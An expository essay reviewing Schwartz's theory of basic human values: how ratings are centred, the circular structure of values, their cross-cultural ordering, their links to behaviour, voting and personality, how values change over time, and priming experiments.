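People use rating scales differently, a problem that rankings avoid. Suppose Anna rates security 6, benevolence 5 and hedonism 4, and Ben rates them 4, 3 and 2. A 4 is Anna's lowest score and Ben's highest, yet both put the three values in the same order and the same distance apart. Researchers deal with this by centring the scores, or subtracting each person's average from each of their ratings. Anna's average is 5 and Ben's is 3, so both end up with 1, 0 and −1. Schwartz recommends a correction of this kind because he thinks trade-offs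 between values guide behaviour, and trade-offs depend on relative importance.

Centring discards any information in a person's average rating. Ben may use rating scales cautiously, or he may care less than Anna about everything. Borg and Bardi (2016) argue in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* that some people may be more guided by values in general. In European Social Survey data from 54,673 adults, people with higher average ratings were somewhat more likely to feel that their lives had a direction, with a correlation of .22. Centring the scores reduced the correlation between valuing self-direction and having this feeling from .23 to .11.

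Centring also restores the constraint that rating had removed. Centred scores add up to zero, so correlations among ten values must again average about −0.11 if the scores vary equally. Some values will therefore look opposed to others even if nobody feels any conflict between them. The arithmetic doesn't determine which values these will be, but Schwartz's theory makes detailed predictions about them.

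### Why people would need several values

Schwartz lists six features of values that most theorists accept, at least implicitly. Most come from his definition of values as beliefs about desirable goals, which apply across situations, serve as standards and are ordered by importance. He adds that values are closely linked to feeling, so people who value independence become upset when something threatens it. He also says that the relative importance of all the relevant values guides action. These features assume that people have several values, so Schwartz needs a separate reason to think that they do.

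Schwartz traces values to three requirements of human life. People have biological needs, they have to coordinate with one another, and their groups have to survive. Conformity, for example, comes from coordination and group survival, since people who live together must restrain impulses that would hurt others. Self-direction comes from the individual's need for mastery and from the need for some independence when dealing with others.

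This is a good reason to expect a society to have several values. It is less clear that every member needs them all, because a group could survive with some people who care mostly about order and others who care mostly about novelty. Schwartz could reply that each of these people still has bodily needs, has to get along with others and depends on a group.

He derived ten basic values from the three requirements. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, later divided six of the ten more finely:

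| Basic value | Goal | Narrower values |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | independent thought and action | thought, action |
| Stimulation | excitement, novelty and challenge | |
| Hedonism | pleasure for oneself | |
| Achievement | success by social standards | |
| Power | status, and control over people and resources | dominance, resources |
| Security | safety and stability of society, relationships and oneself | personal, societal |
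| Conformity | restraint of impulses that would upset others or break rules | rules, interpersonal |
| Tradition | respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | |
| Benevolence | the welfare of people one is close to | caring, dependability |
| Universalism | tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | concern, nature, tolerance |

They also added humility and face, which means keeping up one's public image, for a total of 19 values. The finer divisions can show differences that a questionnaire with broader categories would hide. For example, a study in Italy, Spain and Germany found that people who valued the security of society tended to think immigration had bad consequences, whereas valuing personal security made no difference.

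To check whether the ten values covered everything, researchers in 18 countries added items that they thought were missing. The additions correlated as expected with the existing values, and Schwartz found no further basic value. But in 45% of 255 samples, people's ratings of health were not closely related to their ratings of security, the value to which Schwartz had assigned health. Schwartz and colleagues suggest that health may be a separate value whose meaning varies between cultures.

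### How correlations become a circle

Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, in the order self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition, benevolence, and universalism. Conformity and tradition share one segment because both require people to submit to others' expectations. People can usually serve neighbouring values with the same action. For example, someone who seeks success may also gain authority. Opposite values tend to require incompatible actions. Someone who seeks novelty, for instance, is likely to disturb old customs.

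Two oppositions summarise the circle. Self-direction and stimulation, which favour change, lie opposite security, conformity and tradition, which resist it. Power and achievement, which promote a person's own interests, lie opposite universalism and benevolence, which promote the interests of others. Hedonism has something in common with both the values that favour change and those that promote a person's own interests.

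Researchers test this arrangement with a technique called multidimensional scaling. They calculate the correlation between each pair of the ten values, 45 in all. A program then places ten points on a flat map so that the higher the correlation between two values, the closer their points are. A map can rarely match all 45 correlations exactly, so the program moves the points until the mismatch, called stress, is as small as possible.

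Suppose values form a perfect circle, and each person has one favourite place on it and rates values lower the further they lie from that place, following a cosine curve. If people's favourite places are spread evenly round the circle, the correlation between two values is the cosine of the angle between them. Values a quarter of a circle apart then correlate at 0, and opposite values at −1. If ten values are evenly spaced, neighbours are 36 degrees apart and correlate at .81.

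Some people rate all values high and others rate them all low, which makes the correlations between ratings more positive but can leave their order unchanged. In Borg and Bardi's six samples, between 76% and 100% of the correlations between uncentred ratings were positive. So people who rate tradition highly usually give stimulation, its near opposite, a lower place among their values rather than rejecting it.

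The circle still fits well. When Borg and Bardi forced the points for the large European sample onto a perfect circle, stress rose only from .039 to .045 with centred scores. For 75 Iranian students, it rose from .139 to .153. The circle also predicts how values relate to other things. In the European data, the centred score for tradition had the highest correlation with people's ratings of their own religiousness, at .30. From there, the correlations fell in both directions round the circle to a low of −.18 for hedonism.

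Schwartz reported results from 64,271 respondents in 210 samples from 67 countries. Most of the samples consisted of teachers or students. The usual circle appeared in samples from every country, but not in every sample. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) reports a clear structure in 117 of 123 samples. In the other six, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, the two broad oppositions were present but some of the ten values were not clearly separated. The portrait questionnaire later gave clearer results among Black South Africans and Ugandan girls than the older survey had, so the older survey's abstract format was probably part of the problem.

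Other exceptions may reflect real differences. In *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, Strack and Dobewall analysed 98 samples from 33 countries and concluded that in the less developed countries the structure is closer to an ellipse, with one of the two oppositions weaker.

In *Personal values and their structure under universal and lexical approaches* (2016), Borg, Dobewall and Aavik tested whether Schwartz found a circle because he chose the items with one in mind. They used an inventory of values drawn from the Estonian vocabulary and found the circle again. This is fairly strong evidence that the circle does not depend on Schwartz's wording, although the researchers still chose which words to include.

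The largest recent test, by Schwartz and Cieciuch, gave a 57-item portrait questionnaire in 32 language versions to 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. The questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 narrower values reliably in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most groups. All 19 values appeared in exactly the predicted order on the overall map. Short questionnaires do less well. The 21-item version that the European Social Survey used for its first eleven rounds could distinguish only seven of the original ten values.

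The survey replaced that version in its 2025–26 round with 20 shorter, gender-neutral items. Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) warn in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* that researchers can't directly compare scores from the old and new versions. Schwartz's theory is still the standard one. A scoping review from January 2026, *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, found that his was the most common model of values in the field it covered, with 34 articles using his instruments.

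The number of values depends on how finely a researcher divides the circle, so neither ten nor 19 is the true number. Schwartz compares the circle to the continuous circle of colours, and he wrote in 1992 that his division of it was arbitrary. Researchers have divided it into as few as two broad values. Someone who cares about both the natural environment and equality has one value on the list of ten, universalism, and two on the list of 19. The theory can still describe how close together a person's values are.

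### An order that most societies share

People differ widely in their priorities, but the average ranking of values is much the same in most countries. Schwartz and Bardi compared representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers from 56 nations and about 19,000 students from 54. In the 13 nations, benevolence came first on average, followed by self-direction and universalism, then security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, tradition and power. Teachers and students produced nearly the same order, with benevolence first and power last in both groups. Across all three sets, 83% of the samples correlated at .80 or higher with the average pattern.

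The main exceptions were in Africa. All the Black African samples of students and teachers put conformity first and gave unusually little importance to self-direction, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. Schwartz and Bardi think unreliable answers explain only part of the difference, because the same alternative order appeared consistently. A 2025 study of 9,590 people, *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, found another exception. Respondents put the security of society first, although stimulation and the two kinds of power came last, as they do elsewhere.

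The order could depend on which items Schwartz chose. To check, he and Bardi randomly split the items for each value into two halves, and repeated this twenty times. The two halves gave similar orders, with an average rank correlation of .84. The survey also existed in 39 languages, each with slightly different meanings, so quirks of wording are unlikely to explain the order.

Schwartz and Bardi explain the shared order by what societies need from their members. The most important need is cooperation within families and other close groups, and benevolence supports this even when nobody is watching. Universalism extends goodwill to strangers. This matters in schools and workplaces, but it matters less in a group that keeps to itself, and it may even weaken that group's solidarity in a conflict. Societies also need people to work hard and come up with new ideas, which self-direction encourages.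 Finally, people must be able to satisfy some of their own desires, or they will stop contributing. By this reasoning, power would come last because pursuing it sets members of a group against one another.

This explanation is plausible, but Schwartz and Bardi devised it after seeing the order, and they offer it as a proposal. A simpler possibility is that people everywhere like to appear kind and dislike appearing power-hungry. Schwartz and Bardi cite evidence from Finland and Israel that people who are keen to make a good impression do not consistently rate the socially approved values higher. This makes it less likely that people are deliberately flattering themselves, but nearly everyone may still have learned which values a good person is supposed to have. Schwartz and Bardi would partly agree, since they propose that societies teach these values because they are useful.

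### Whether the circle exists within a person

Most of this evidence compares different people, whereas Schwartz's theory is about conflicts that each person experiences. A pattern across people need not hold within any of them. Fast typists may make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have practiced more, but any one typist is likely to make more mistakes when she types faster. Similarly, power and benevolence could lie on opposite sides of the map because some families teach one and some teach the other, even if nobody felt torn between them.

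Gollan and Witte found in 2014 that the circle also describes the ratings of individual adults. Borg, Bardi and Schwartz reached the same conclusion in *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?* (2017) using unfolding, a technique that places people and values on the same map. Each person should end up close to the values they rate highly and far from those they rate low. If many people gave top ratings to both tradition and stimulation and low ratings to everything in between, the program could not produce Schwartz's circle.

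They applied this technique to five samples: a representative sample of 2,261 British residents, 151 American adults, two groups of British students and one group of Iranian students. In each sample, the values formed a clear circle, largely in the predicted order, and the map represented most individuals well. These analyses used centred ratings. When Borg and Bardi repeated the analysis with the original ratings, a two-dimensional map of 69 British students showed no circle. The circle appeared only when they added a third dimension, which mostly reflected each student's average rating. Once they had allowed for that, the ten values lay almost entirely in one plane, in a rough circle.

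This is a good reply to the example of the families, because the map has to fit each person's whole set of ratings. However, the program places the values on the map using everybody's answers, and one set of ratings per person can't show how that person's values change relative to one another. To see that, researchers have to question the same people repeatedly.

*The structure of intraindividual value change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) reports four longitudinal studies of how people's values change. When a value became more important to someone, compatible values tended to become more important too, and conflicting values tended to become less important. Centring scores would force a rise in one value to be balanced by falls in others, but not specifically in those on the opposite side of Schwartz's circle, so the direction of the changes supports his model.

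A more demanding test is whether Schwartz's circle also appears in what people do from day to day. For *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states* (2021), overlapping samples of 449, 293 and 218 adults completed a portrait questionnaire and then reported for a week how important various values were in their everyday actions. The researchers could therefore look for the circle across people and within each person, both in general priorities and in daily actions. All four patterns agreed with the circle to some degree, but with deviations.

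Some deviation is to be expected. Schwartz points out that people can and do pursue competing values, though in different acts, times and settings. A man who goes to church on Sunday and climbs mountains on Saturday might sincerely rate both tradition and stimulation highly. The theory implies that he will have trouble pursuing both at the same time.

### Looking for a person with one value

Montes and Sierra wrote that an agent very rarely has only one value. Schwartz makes the stronger claim that everyone has numerous values, and adds that people in all cultures recognise the same ten. But people can recognise a value without holding it. A miser, for example, can tell tradition from benevolence and rate them differently without caring about either.

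The size of the ratings is more informative. In the European data, the average rating ran from 2.0 for benevolence to 3.5 for power, with an average of 2.7 across all ten values. Borg and Bardi appear to use the survey's original coding, in which 1 means "very much like me" and 6 means "not like me at all". If so, respondents on average rated even the portrait of a power-seeker between "somewhat like me" and "a little like me".

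Suppose a person with only one value would answer 1, "very much like me", for that value and 6 for each of the other nine, an average of 5.5. Since the overall average is 2.7, such people could make up at most 38% of the sample, and only if everyone else answered 1 for every portrait. If everyone else averaged 2, "like me", the share would be 20%. The true share is probably much smaller, since few people are likely to identify so strongly with the portrait of power.

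This supports Montes and Sierra about people, but only if we take the answers at face value. A respondent who has never thought about humility may still decide that a humble person is a little like her, because she has just read a description of one and most of the available answers express some similarity. Some people also tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire contains. None of the 327 British psychology students in one of Borg and Bardi's samples marked any of Schwartz's 57 items as opposed to their principles. That may show how widely people share these values, or only that people find it hard to oppose things like wisdom and loyalty when they see them on a list.

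The circle also doesn't prove that each person has several values. The earlier calculation produced a perfect circle even though each person in it had one favourite place on the circle and rated everything else by its distance from there. Someone who cared only about tradition might rate conformity and security fairly highly because they resemble tradition, or because they help to preserve it. Miceli and Castelfranchi would call a rating given for the second reason an ordinary evaluation of a means. A questionnaire can't distinguish this person from one who also values conformity and security for their own sake.

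Sommer and colleagues found a different problem when they tested the European Social Survey's new items on 21 people living in Germany. Some of the refugees from Ukraine asked whether they should answer as they were before the war or as they were now, and one participant thought traditions didn't matter for the moment because they were living in a foreign culture. The researchers added the word "now" to the instructions. This made the instructions clearer, but it also made it harder to tell whether someone who gives tradition a low rating has stopped valuing it or has no opportunity to act on it.

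A ranking cannot identify a person who holds only one value, and a rating can do so only if she dismisses everything else on the list. Researchers would learn more by asking people to justify a variety of their own decisions before showing them any list. Someone who gave the same reason for her choice of job, friends, holidays and political party would be much more likely to hold only one value than someone who gave one item a 7.

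## Whether value priorities predict what people do

If a questionnaire measures people's values, their answers should help predict what they do elsewhere. For example, someone who rates tradition highly should follow more religious customs than someone who rates it low. Studies that test such predictions avoid circular reasoning because they measure values and conduct separately.

### Which values show in conduct

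*Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) reports three studies of common, recurrent behaviours chosen in advance to express each of Schwartz's ten values. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the behaviours that express them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related to theirs, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. Benevolence was therefore among the worst predictors of behaviour, although people in most countries rate it as their most important value.

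Many studies of values and behaviour rely on people's own reports of both. A woman who likes to think of herself as adventurous may overstate how much she values excitement and how often she takes risks, so her two answers agree even if she rarely takes any. Having other people rate the behaviour partly solves this problem. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2017), in *Value tradeoffs propel and inhibit behavior*, had 1,857 people in Italy, Poland, Russia and the United States report their values and rate both their own behaviour and a partner's. The 19 kinds of behaviour, one for each of Schwartz's narrower values, could be told apart in both the self-ratings and the partners' ratings, so partners were evidently reporting more than a general good or bad impression. But a partner sees mostly what happens at home, and may judge the woman adventurous because she often says she is.

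Experimental games avoid both problems because researchers can directly record how people divide money. The University of Helsinki's *Self-presentation and values*, a research group's summary of its work, reports that values predict both a person's decisions in such games and how altruistic the person is according to peers.

### Why kindness is harder to predict than adventure

Bardi and Schwartz attribute the differences in how well values predict behaviour to social pressure. When a colleague leaves, nearly everyone in the office contributes to the present, including people who care little about others' welfare, so contributing is weak evidence of benevolence. Nobody expects office workers to go rock climbing, so those who do are mostly people who value excitement. On this account, values motivate behaviour, but norms make the connection harder to observe.

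Another possibility is that people's ratings of benevolence differ too little to predict behaviour well. If a value correlates at .40 with some behaviour, halving the differences between people's ratings would lower the correlation to about .21, even if the value still affected each person just as much. Schwartz and Bardi found high ratings for benevolence, which leave little room for differences at the upper end of the scale. The low average ratings for tradition and stimulation are compatible with large differences, since some people may live by tradition while many others ignore it.

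These explanations make different predictions about kind acts that nobody expects, such as giving a kidney to a stranger. If social pressure hides the effect of benevolence, benevolence should predict these acts better than it predicts contributions to a leaving present. If the ratings are too similar, it should do no better. The Helsinki group's work favours social pressure, since the group found that conformity to social norms alters the connection between values and behaviour, which similar ratings alone would not explain.

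Some acts are also harder to interpret than others. A student who works late may want to excel, to please her parents or to be sure of a job, so her late nights are weak evidence that she values achievement, conformity or security. Some questions about behaviour nearly repeat the value itself. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen (2024), in *Basic personal values and vote choice in 20 European countries*, give the example of an item about doing risky things for the thrill of it, which is meant to measure behaviour that expresses stimulation. Anyone who has just said that thrills are important to her is likely to agree with it, which could make stimulation look like a better predictor than it is.

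### Correlations around the circle

Researchers used to relate behaviour to one or two values that seemed relevant, or to search a long list of values for significant correlations. Schwartz, in *Value Priorities and Behavior*, criticised both approaches, arguing that people act on trade-offs among competing values. If he is right, an act should correlate most positively with the value it best expresses, less positively with that value's neighbours on the circle of values, and negatively with the values on the opposite side. The correlations, plotted in order round the circle, should form a wave with one peak and one trough.

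Feldman, Chao and colleagues, in *The motivation and inhibition of breaking the rules*, looked for such a wave in unethical conduct, which includes lying, cheating and stealing. Some earlier studies had linked achievement to more unethical conduct and others to less, and only five of the 17 used Schwartz's theory. Feldman and colleagues combined 16 samples totalling 107,087 people. They studied attitudes in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, and behaviour in the laboratory and on Facebook. The wave appeared in all three. People who prioritised power and achievement were more unethical, and people who prioritised others' welfare, or tradition, conformity and security, were less so. Stimulation and self-direction generally went with more unethical conduct, but how much more depended on the context. That makes sense, since a person who values independence has a reason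 to break rules she disagrees with but no particular reason to steal.

The pattern also shows that people can refrain from the same act for different reasons. In Feldman and colleagues' account, concern for others keeps people from harming them, while conformity keeps people from breaking rules whether or not anyone gets hurt. *Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors* develops this idea into a general method for working out what motivates a behaviour from how it relates to the whole system of values. Its meta-analysis found both similarities and differences between the motives for helpful and antisocial behaviour, so antisocial behaviour is not simply the absence of helpfulness.

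*Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours* (Joyal-Desmarais, 2024) reports a result that fits the circle less well. In four datasets covering 176,216 people in 78 countries, people oriented toward others reported more helping and volunteering and less theft and violence, as expected. But people oriented toward themselves tended to report more of both the helpful and the harmful behaviours, although their link with helping varied considerably between nations. The circle implies that people who give priority to power should help less. Some of them may volunteer to gain status, or people who rate everything highly may also report doing more of everything. The study also combined values with motives and personality traits, so the result isn't about values alone.

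A wave of correlations across the ten values is better evidence of trade-offs than a single correlation, because ten numbers have to fall in the right order, but it is not proof. Suppose that tradition is the only value that affects churchgoing, that the two correlate at .40, and that tradition and hedonism correlate at −.50. Churchgoing will then correlate at −.20 with hedonism, even though hedonism has no effect on it. Centred scores add to the problem, because positive correlations with some values then force negative correlations with others. To show that several values contribute, researchers have to test whether each one still predicts the behaviour when the others are held constant.

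### Voting

Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen did this for voting, using European Social Survey answers from 20,464 people in 20 countries who had voted in their last national election. They relied on political scientists' ratings, from 0 to 10, of the party each person had voted for, rather than on voters' descriptions of their own politics. One scale ran from economic left to right. Another, the cultural scale, ran from parties that favour expanded personal freedoms to parties that favour order, tradition and the nation.

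Differences in values accounted for 8% of the variation in voters' cultural positions within a country, 4% of the variation in their economic positions, and 1% of the variation in how strongly their parties opposed elites. These shares correspond to correlations of about .28, .20 and .10. Universalism was the best predictor. People who valued it more tended to vote for parties that were economically left-wing or culturally liberal.

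When Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen entered all ten values into one model, using uncentred ratings, five still predicted whether people voted left or right in general. Universalism went with voting left, while security, power, conformity and tradition went with voting right. Benevolence, achievement and self-direction had predicted voting when tested one at a time, but did not in the joint model. This is evidence that votes reflect more than one value. It doesn't show that each voter weighed all five, because some may have voted for order and others for low taxes.

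The relation between values and voting also depended on which issues the parties emphasised. Among voters for parties that stressed cultural issues, those who valued security more chose parties that were markedly more traditional. Among voters for parties that said little about those issues, the relation was close to zero and slightly reversed. This agrees with Schwartz's view that a value influences an act only if it is relevant to the act as well as important to the person. However, emphasis on economic issues weakened the relation between universalism and economic voting.

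People who hold the same value can also vote in opposite ways, depending on where they live. In Western Europe, people who valued tradition tended to vote for the economic right, but in post-communist countries they tended to vote for the economic left. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen suggest that conservative voters in post-communist countries may want to preserve a past with more welfare and redistribution. Researchers who want to predict votes from a value therefore have to know what local voters think that value requires.

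Education made a larger difference than region. Values accounted for 13% of the variation in cultural voting among people with degrees and 5% among people without. Graduates may know more about what parties stand for, which would help them vote in line with their values. But Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen call this explanation tentative, because class and family background may also have less influence on graduates' votes.

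### What a correlation of .2 or .3 means for one person

The correlations for voting are typical of the better results in this field. A correlation of .3 means that a value accounts for 9% of the variation in a behaviour, and a correlation of .2 means that it accounts for 4%. Suppose a researcher picks two people at random and guesses that the one who rates the value higher will also show more of the behaviour. If both measures follow a bell curve, the guess will be right about 60% of the time with a correlation of .3 and 56% with .2, compared with 50% by chance. Correlations of this size are a poor basis for predicting one person's vote, but a political party can use them to decide which of two districts to campaign in.

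Poor measurement accounts for some of the weakness. The survey that Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen used measures nine of the ten values with only two questions each, and the two answers don't always agree well. A longer questionnaire would probably predict votes somewhat better.

Single acts are also hard to predict because so much else affects them. A man who values benevolence may fail to visit a sick friend on Tuesday because his car has broken down. Over a year, such accidents largely cancel out, while his benevolence influences him at every opportunity to help. If a value correlates at .20 with each of ten helpful acts, and the acts correlate at .20 with one another, the value will correlate at .38 with their total. With a hundred acts, the figure would be .44. The gain levels off because helpful acts have other causes in common, such as free time, which don't cancel out.

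Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen therefore find it surprising that values predict a single vote so well. They cite a 2019 study by Skimina and colleagues of more than 200 self-reported behaviours, in which only religious ones, such as praying, were as strongly related to values as voting is. One reason may be that voters choose among programmes that each cover many issues, so a vote resembles a sum of smaller decisions.

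### Values and personality traits

A questionnaire about values might just be measuring personality traits, which summarise how people usually behave, think and feel. If so, values would only describe what people do, not explain it. Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi tested this possibility in *Personality Traits and Personal Values* by combining 60 studies that measured Schwartz's ten values and the five broad traits psychologists use most: openness to experience, agreeableness, extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability.

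The correlations between values and traits were corrected for measurement error, to estimate how strong they would be if the questionnaires were perfectly reliable. If a value and a trait were the same thing, their corrected correlation would be close to 1. Only two of the 50 exceeded .50: agreeableness with benevolence (.61, or .45 before correction) and openness to experience with self-direction (.52). Emotional stability had no clear relation to any value.

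For most of the other traits, the correlations with values followed the expected wave. The correlation with agreeableness, for example, fell from .61 for benevolence to .39 for its neighbour universalism, −.11 for hedonism and −.42 for power, then rose to .26 for conformity. Conscientiousness had more than one peak, because conscientious people tend to value both achievement and following rules.

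Even these moderate figures may be too high. One portrait in Schwartz's questionnaire describes a woman who finds it important to live in secure surroundings, which is a value, and who avoids anything that might endanger her safety, which is closer to a trait. Parks-Leduc and colleagues found that most of their predicted relations were stronger in studies that used portraits than in those that used Schwartz's older list of abstract values.

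Values and traits are therefore different, but this doesn't show that values have their own effect on behavior. A trait such as openness might lead a man both to value independence and to travel alone, and valuing independence might then have no effect on whether he travels alone.

### How long values last

A value that changed from week to week could hardly explain a career or a lifelong habit. Later studies found that values change during adult life, although psychologists at first assumed they stay constant. *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) combined 35 studies that measured values at least twice. The table below shows how far average ratings moved, in standard deviations, for the four broad groups of values in Schwartz's circle. An empty cell means the paper reports no significant result.

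| Between the measurements | Concern for others | Resisting change | Own interests | Favouring change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing of time only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Education | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Emigration | | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Regional economic events | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| War and terrorism | | 0.94 | | |
| Programmes meant to change values | 0.51 | | 0.50 | |

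Ratings changed about as much when time merely passed as when people went through education or emigrated, so the table gives little reason to think that going to university changes values more than growing older does. There is stronger evidence that war and terrorism change values more than time alone. The low end of the estimate for war and terrorism, 0.62, is above the high end for time alone, 0.58, although the war and terrorism estimate is based on only three samples.

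The table does not show whether values became more or less important. Pop and David did not predict a direction, and groups on opposite sides of the circle all have positive figures, though the circle implies that one side should become less important when the other becomes more so. The figures probably measure the size of each change regardless of direction. If so, they exaggerate how much values change, because random fluctuations in either direction would count as change.

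People can also keep their positions relative to one another when the average changes. If a war makes everyone in a town value security more by the same amount, the most cautious person before the war is still the most cautious afterwards, and a questionnaire from before the war can still predict who will buy extra locks. The changes over time are small compared with the differences between people. Two people picked at random differ by about 1.1 standard deviations on average, roughly three times the typical change in the table.

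Twin studies suggest one reason why such differences might last. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins' ratings of a value correlate at .50 and fraternal twins' at .30, the usual method doubles the gap and attributes 40% of the variation to genes. This method assumes that parents and others treat fraternal twins as similarly as they treat identical twins. Parks-Leduc and colleagues cite two 2011 studies, by Knafo and Spinath and by Schermer and colleagues, as evidence that values have both genetic and environmental origins. But the same genes could make someone both value excitement and enjoy heights, so they might explain why she climbs even if her values have no effect.

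### Whether conduct shapes values

People may also come to value what they already do. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen imagine a voter who picks a party because its leader has a nice voice, notices that the party campaigns for environmental regulation, and gradually comes to think that nature is important. They can't rule this out with their data, because the survey asked about values after people had voted. They think it most likely that values and votes influence each other and that other things influence both.

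Parks-Leduc and colleagues describe how values could in turn influence traits. A girl who values benevolence looks after her younger brothers, and caring for others becomes part of her personality after some years. It is as easy to imagine the reverse, in which she looks after her brothers because her parents make her, and comes to value caring because she is good at it.

Measuring values before people act would help show whether values influence behavior, since next year's vote can't affect this year's answers. But a voter may have supported the same party for twenty years, and her earlier votes could have shaped the values that seem to predict the next one. Surveying more people wouldn't solve this problem, because the correlation would look the same whether values shaped votes or votes shaped values. Researchers would have to change how important a value is to someone, or bring it to mind,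 and see whether the person then acts differently.

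## What experiments show about values at the moment of choice

Experimenters can strengthen a value or activate it (bring it to mind) in people picked at random. If those people then behave differently from the others, the difference can't come from their upbringing, personality or habits, as it could in the studies of voting.

### Bringing a value to mind

Researchers usually activate a value by priming, in which people encounter words or ideas related to the value in one task and then make an apparently unrelated decision. In *Motivated decision-making*, Verplanken and Holland (2002) primed people to think about protecting the environment before they chose between products such as televisions. Primed participants paid more attention to environmental information about the products, gave it more weight and chose greener products, but only if environmental values were central to how they saw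 themselves.

To choose greener televisions, participants needed both to value the environment and to be reminded of that value, so reading words about nature was not enough by itself. This fits Dietrich and List's theory, in which a consideration affects a choice only while it motivates the agent. It may also help explain why values predict behaviour so weakly. Suppose a value correlates at .40 with buying green products among shoppers who have it in mind, and not at all among the rest. If half of them have it in mind, the correlation across all shoppers will be about .20, which is no higher than the correlations for voting.

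In Verplanken and Holland's six studies, methods other than priming also led people to act on their central values. People chose in line with a central value after acting against it in an unrelated setting, perhaps because the lapse reminded them of it. People for whom altruistic values were central acted on them by donating when the experimenters had made them focus on themselves. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on a quirk of one priming task.

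### Changing one value and watching the others

Rokeach changed people's values by making them dissatisfied with how they ranked those values, a method known as self-confrontation. As Steinert explains, Rokeach thought people overestimate how moral and competent they are, and that some will revise their values when they learn that these don't match what they expect of themselves. In his best-known version, Rokeach told American students that their peers had ranked freedom first and equality eleventh, which suggested that those peers cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. Months later, the students he had told were more likely than a control group to respond to a recruitment letter from the NAACP, a civil rights organisation.

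Rokeach concentrated on the values he had targeted. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009), in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, looked at what happens to the others. They asked 175 students at Cardiff University to rank 16 values. Students in four of the five groups then saw an invented average ranking, supposedly from their fellow students, with four values of one broad kind at the top. They compared it with their own ranking, read a description of people with such priorities, and wrote down why students might have them. The fifth group studied a passage about memory. Finally, everyone ranked 16 different values, so nobody could simply copy the invented ranking. The researchers excluded nine students who suspected what the study was about. The table shows how many places each kind of value rose or fell on average:

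| Kind of value at the top of the invented ranking | Concern for others | Own interests | Favouring change | Resisting change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | +2.34 | −2.60 | −0.13 | +0.38 |
| Own interests | −2.49 | +2.33 | +0.12 | −0.31 |
| Favouring change | −0.30 | −0.49 | +2.40 | −1.76 |
| Resisting change | +0.21 | −0.59 | −2.17 | +2.74 |
| None (control group) | −0.06 | −0.25 | +0.18 | +0.05 |

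In every treated group, the favoured values rose by more than two places and the values opposite them on the value circle fell by about as much. The other two kinds of values changed no more than in the control group. The ranking format alone can't explain why the opposite values fell rather than the others. The students also weren't copying the invented ranking, since it placed the opposite values no lower than the unrelated ones.

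However, the students may have ranked the second list as they imagined the people in the description would, which would show that they know which values conflict, but not that their own priorities had changed. The experiment also ended within the session and did not measure behaviour. Other changes have lasted longer. Maio and colleagues note that the effects of Rokeach's method have lasted more than six months, and Steinert cites a 2014 experiment by Arieli and colleagues in which self-persuasion raised the importance participants gave to benevolence for up to a month.

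### Priming a value to weaken its opposite

If values conflict in the way the circle implies, activating one should also make people less likely to act on its opposite. Maio and colleagues tested this in four more experiments with Cardiff students. In one, 58 students unscrambled sentences containing words about security (such as "social order" and "clean"), self-direction (such as "freedom") or clothing. They then had to do tasks with a leaky pen and sticky old crayons at a desk that had cleaning wipes on it. They scored 4 if they used the wipes or asked for a new pen during the first task, and 1 if they never did. The average score was 3.21 after the security words, 2.84 after the clothing words and 2.30 after the self-direction words.

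In another experiment, 60 students memorised similar words before a 48-question quiz and could ask for more information about the answers. The number of answers they asked about, as a share of those they didn't know, averaged 46% after self-direction words, 36% after neutral words and 24% after security words. In both experiments the two primed groups clearly differed from each other, but neither differed reliably from the neutral group.

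A third experiment, with 116 students, compared the effects of priming tradition and stimulation. Students rated themselves against the average student on 20 good traits and 20 bad ones. On the bad traits, a total of 100 meant "no better than average", and higher totals meant that students admitted fewer faults. The totals were about 110 after tradition words, 117 after neutral words and 121 after stimulation words. Priming made no difference to ratings on the good traits.

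The last experiment, with 112 students, used words to prime achievement or benevolence and then measured behavior related to both values. Students had five minutes to find 24 hidden words. The researcher then said he had run out of money and asked whether they would take part in another study unpaid. Compared with neutral words, achievement words raised the number of hidden words found by 0.88 standard deviations and lowered the time volunteered by 0.60. Benevolence words raised the time volunteered by 0.98 and lowered the number of hidden words found by 0.37, though this last difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

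The positive effects could come from single words. "Clean" was among the security words and "helpful" among the benevolence words, and the researchers measured cleaning and helping. The negative effects are better evidence about values, because none of the achievement words mentions refusing to help. But the effect sizes in the last experiment are hard to believe. When a value correlates at .3 with a behaviour, people who differ by one standard deviation in the value differ on average by only 0.3 standard deviations in the behaviour. Memorising a few words about benevolence reportedly had three times that effect.

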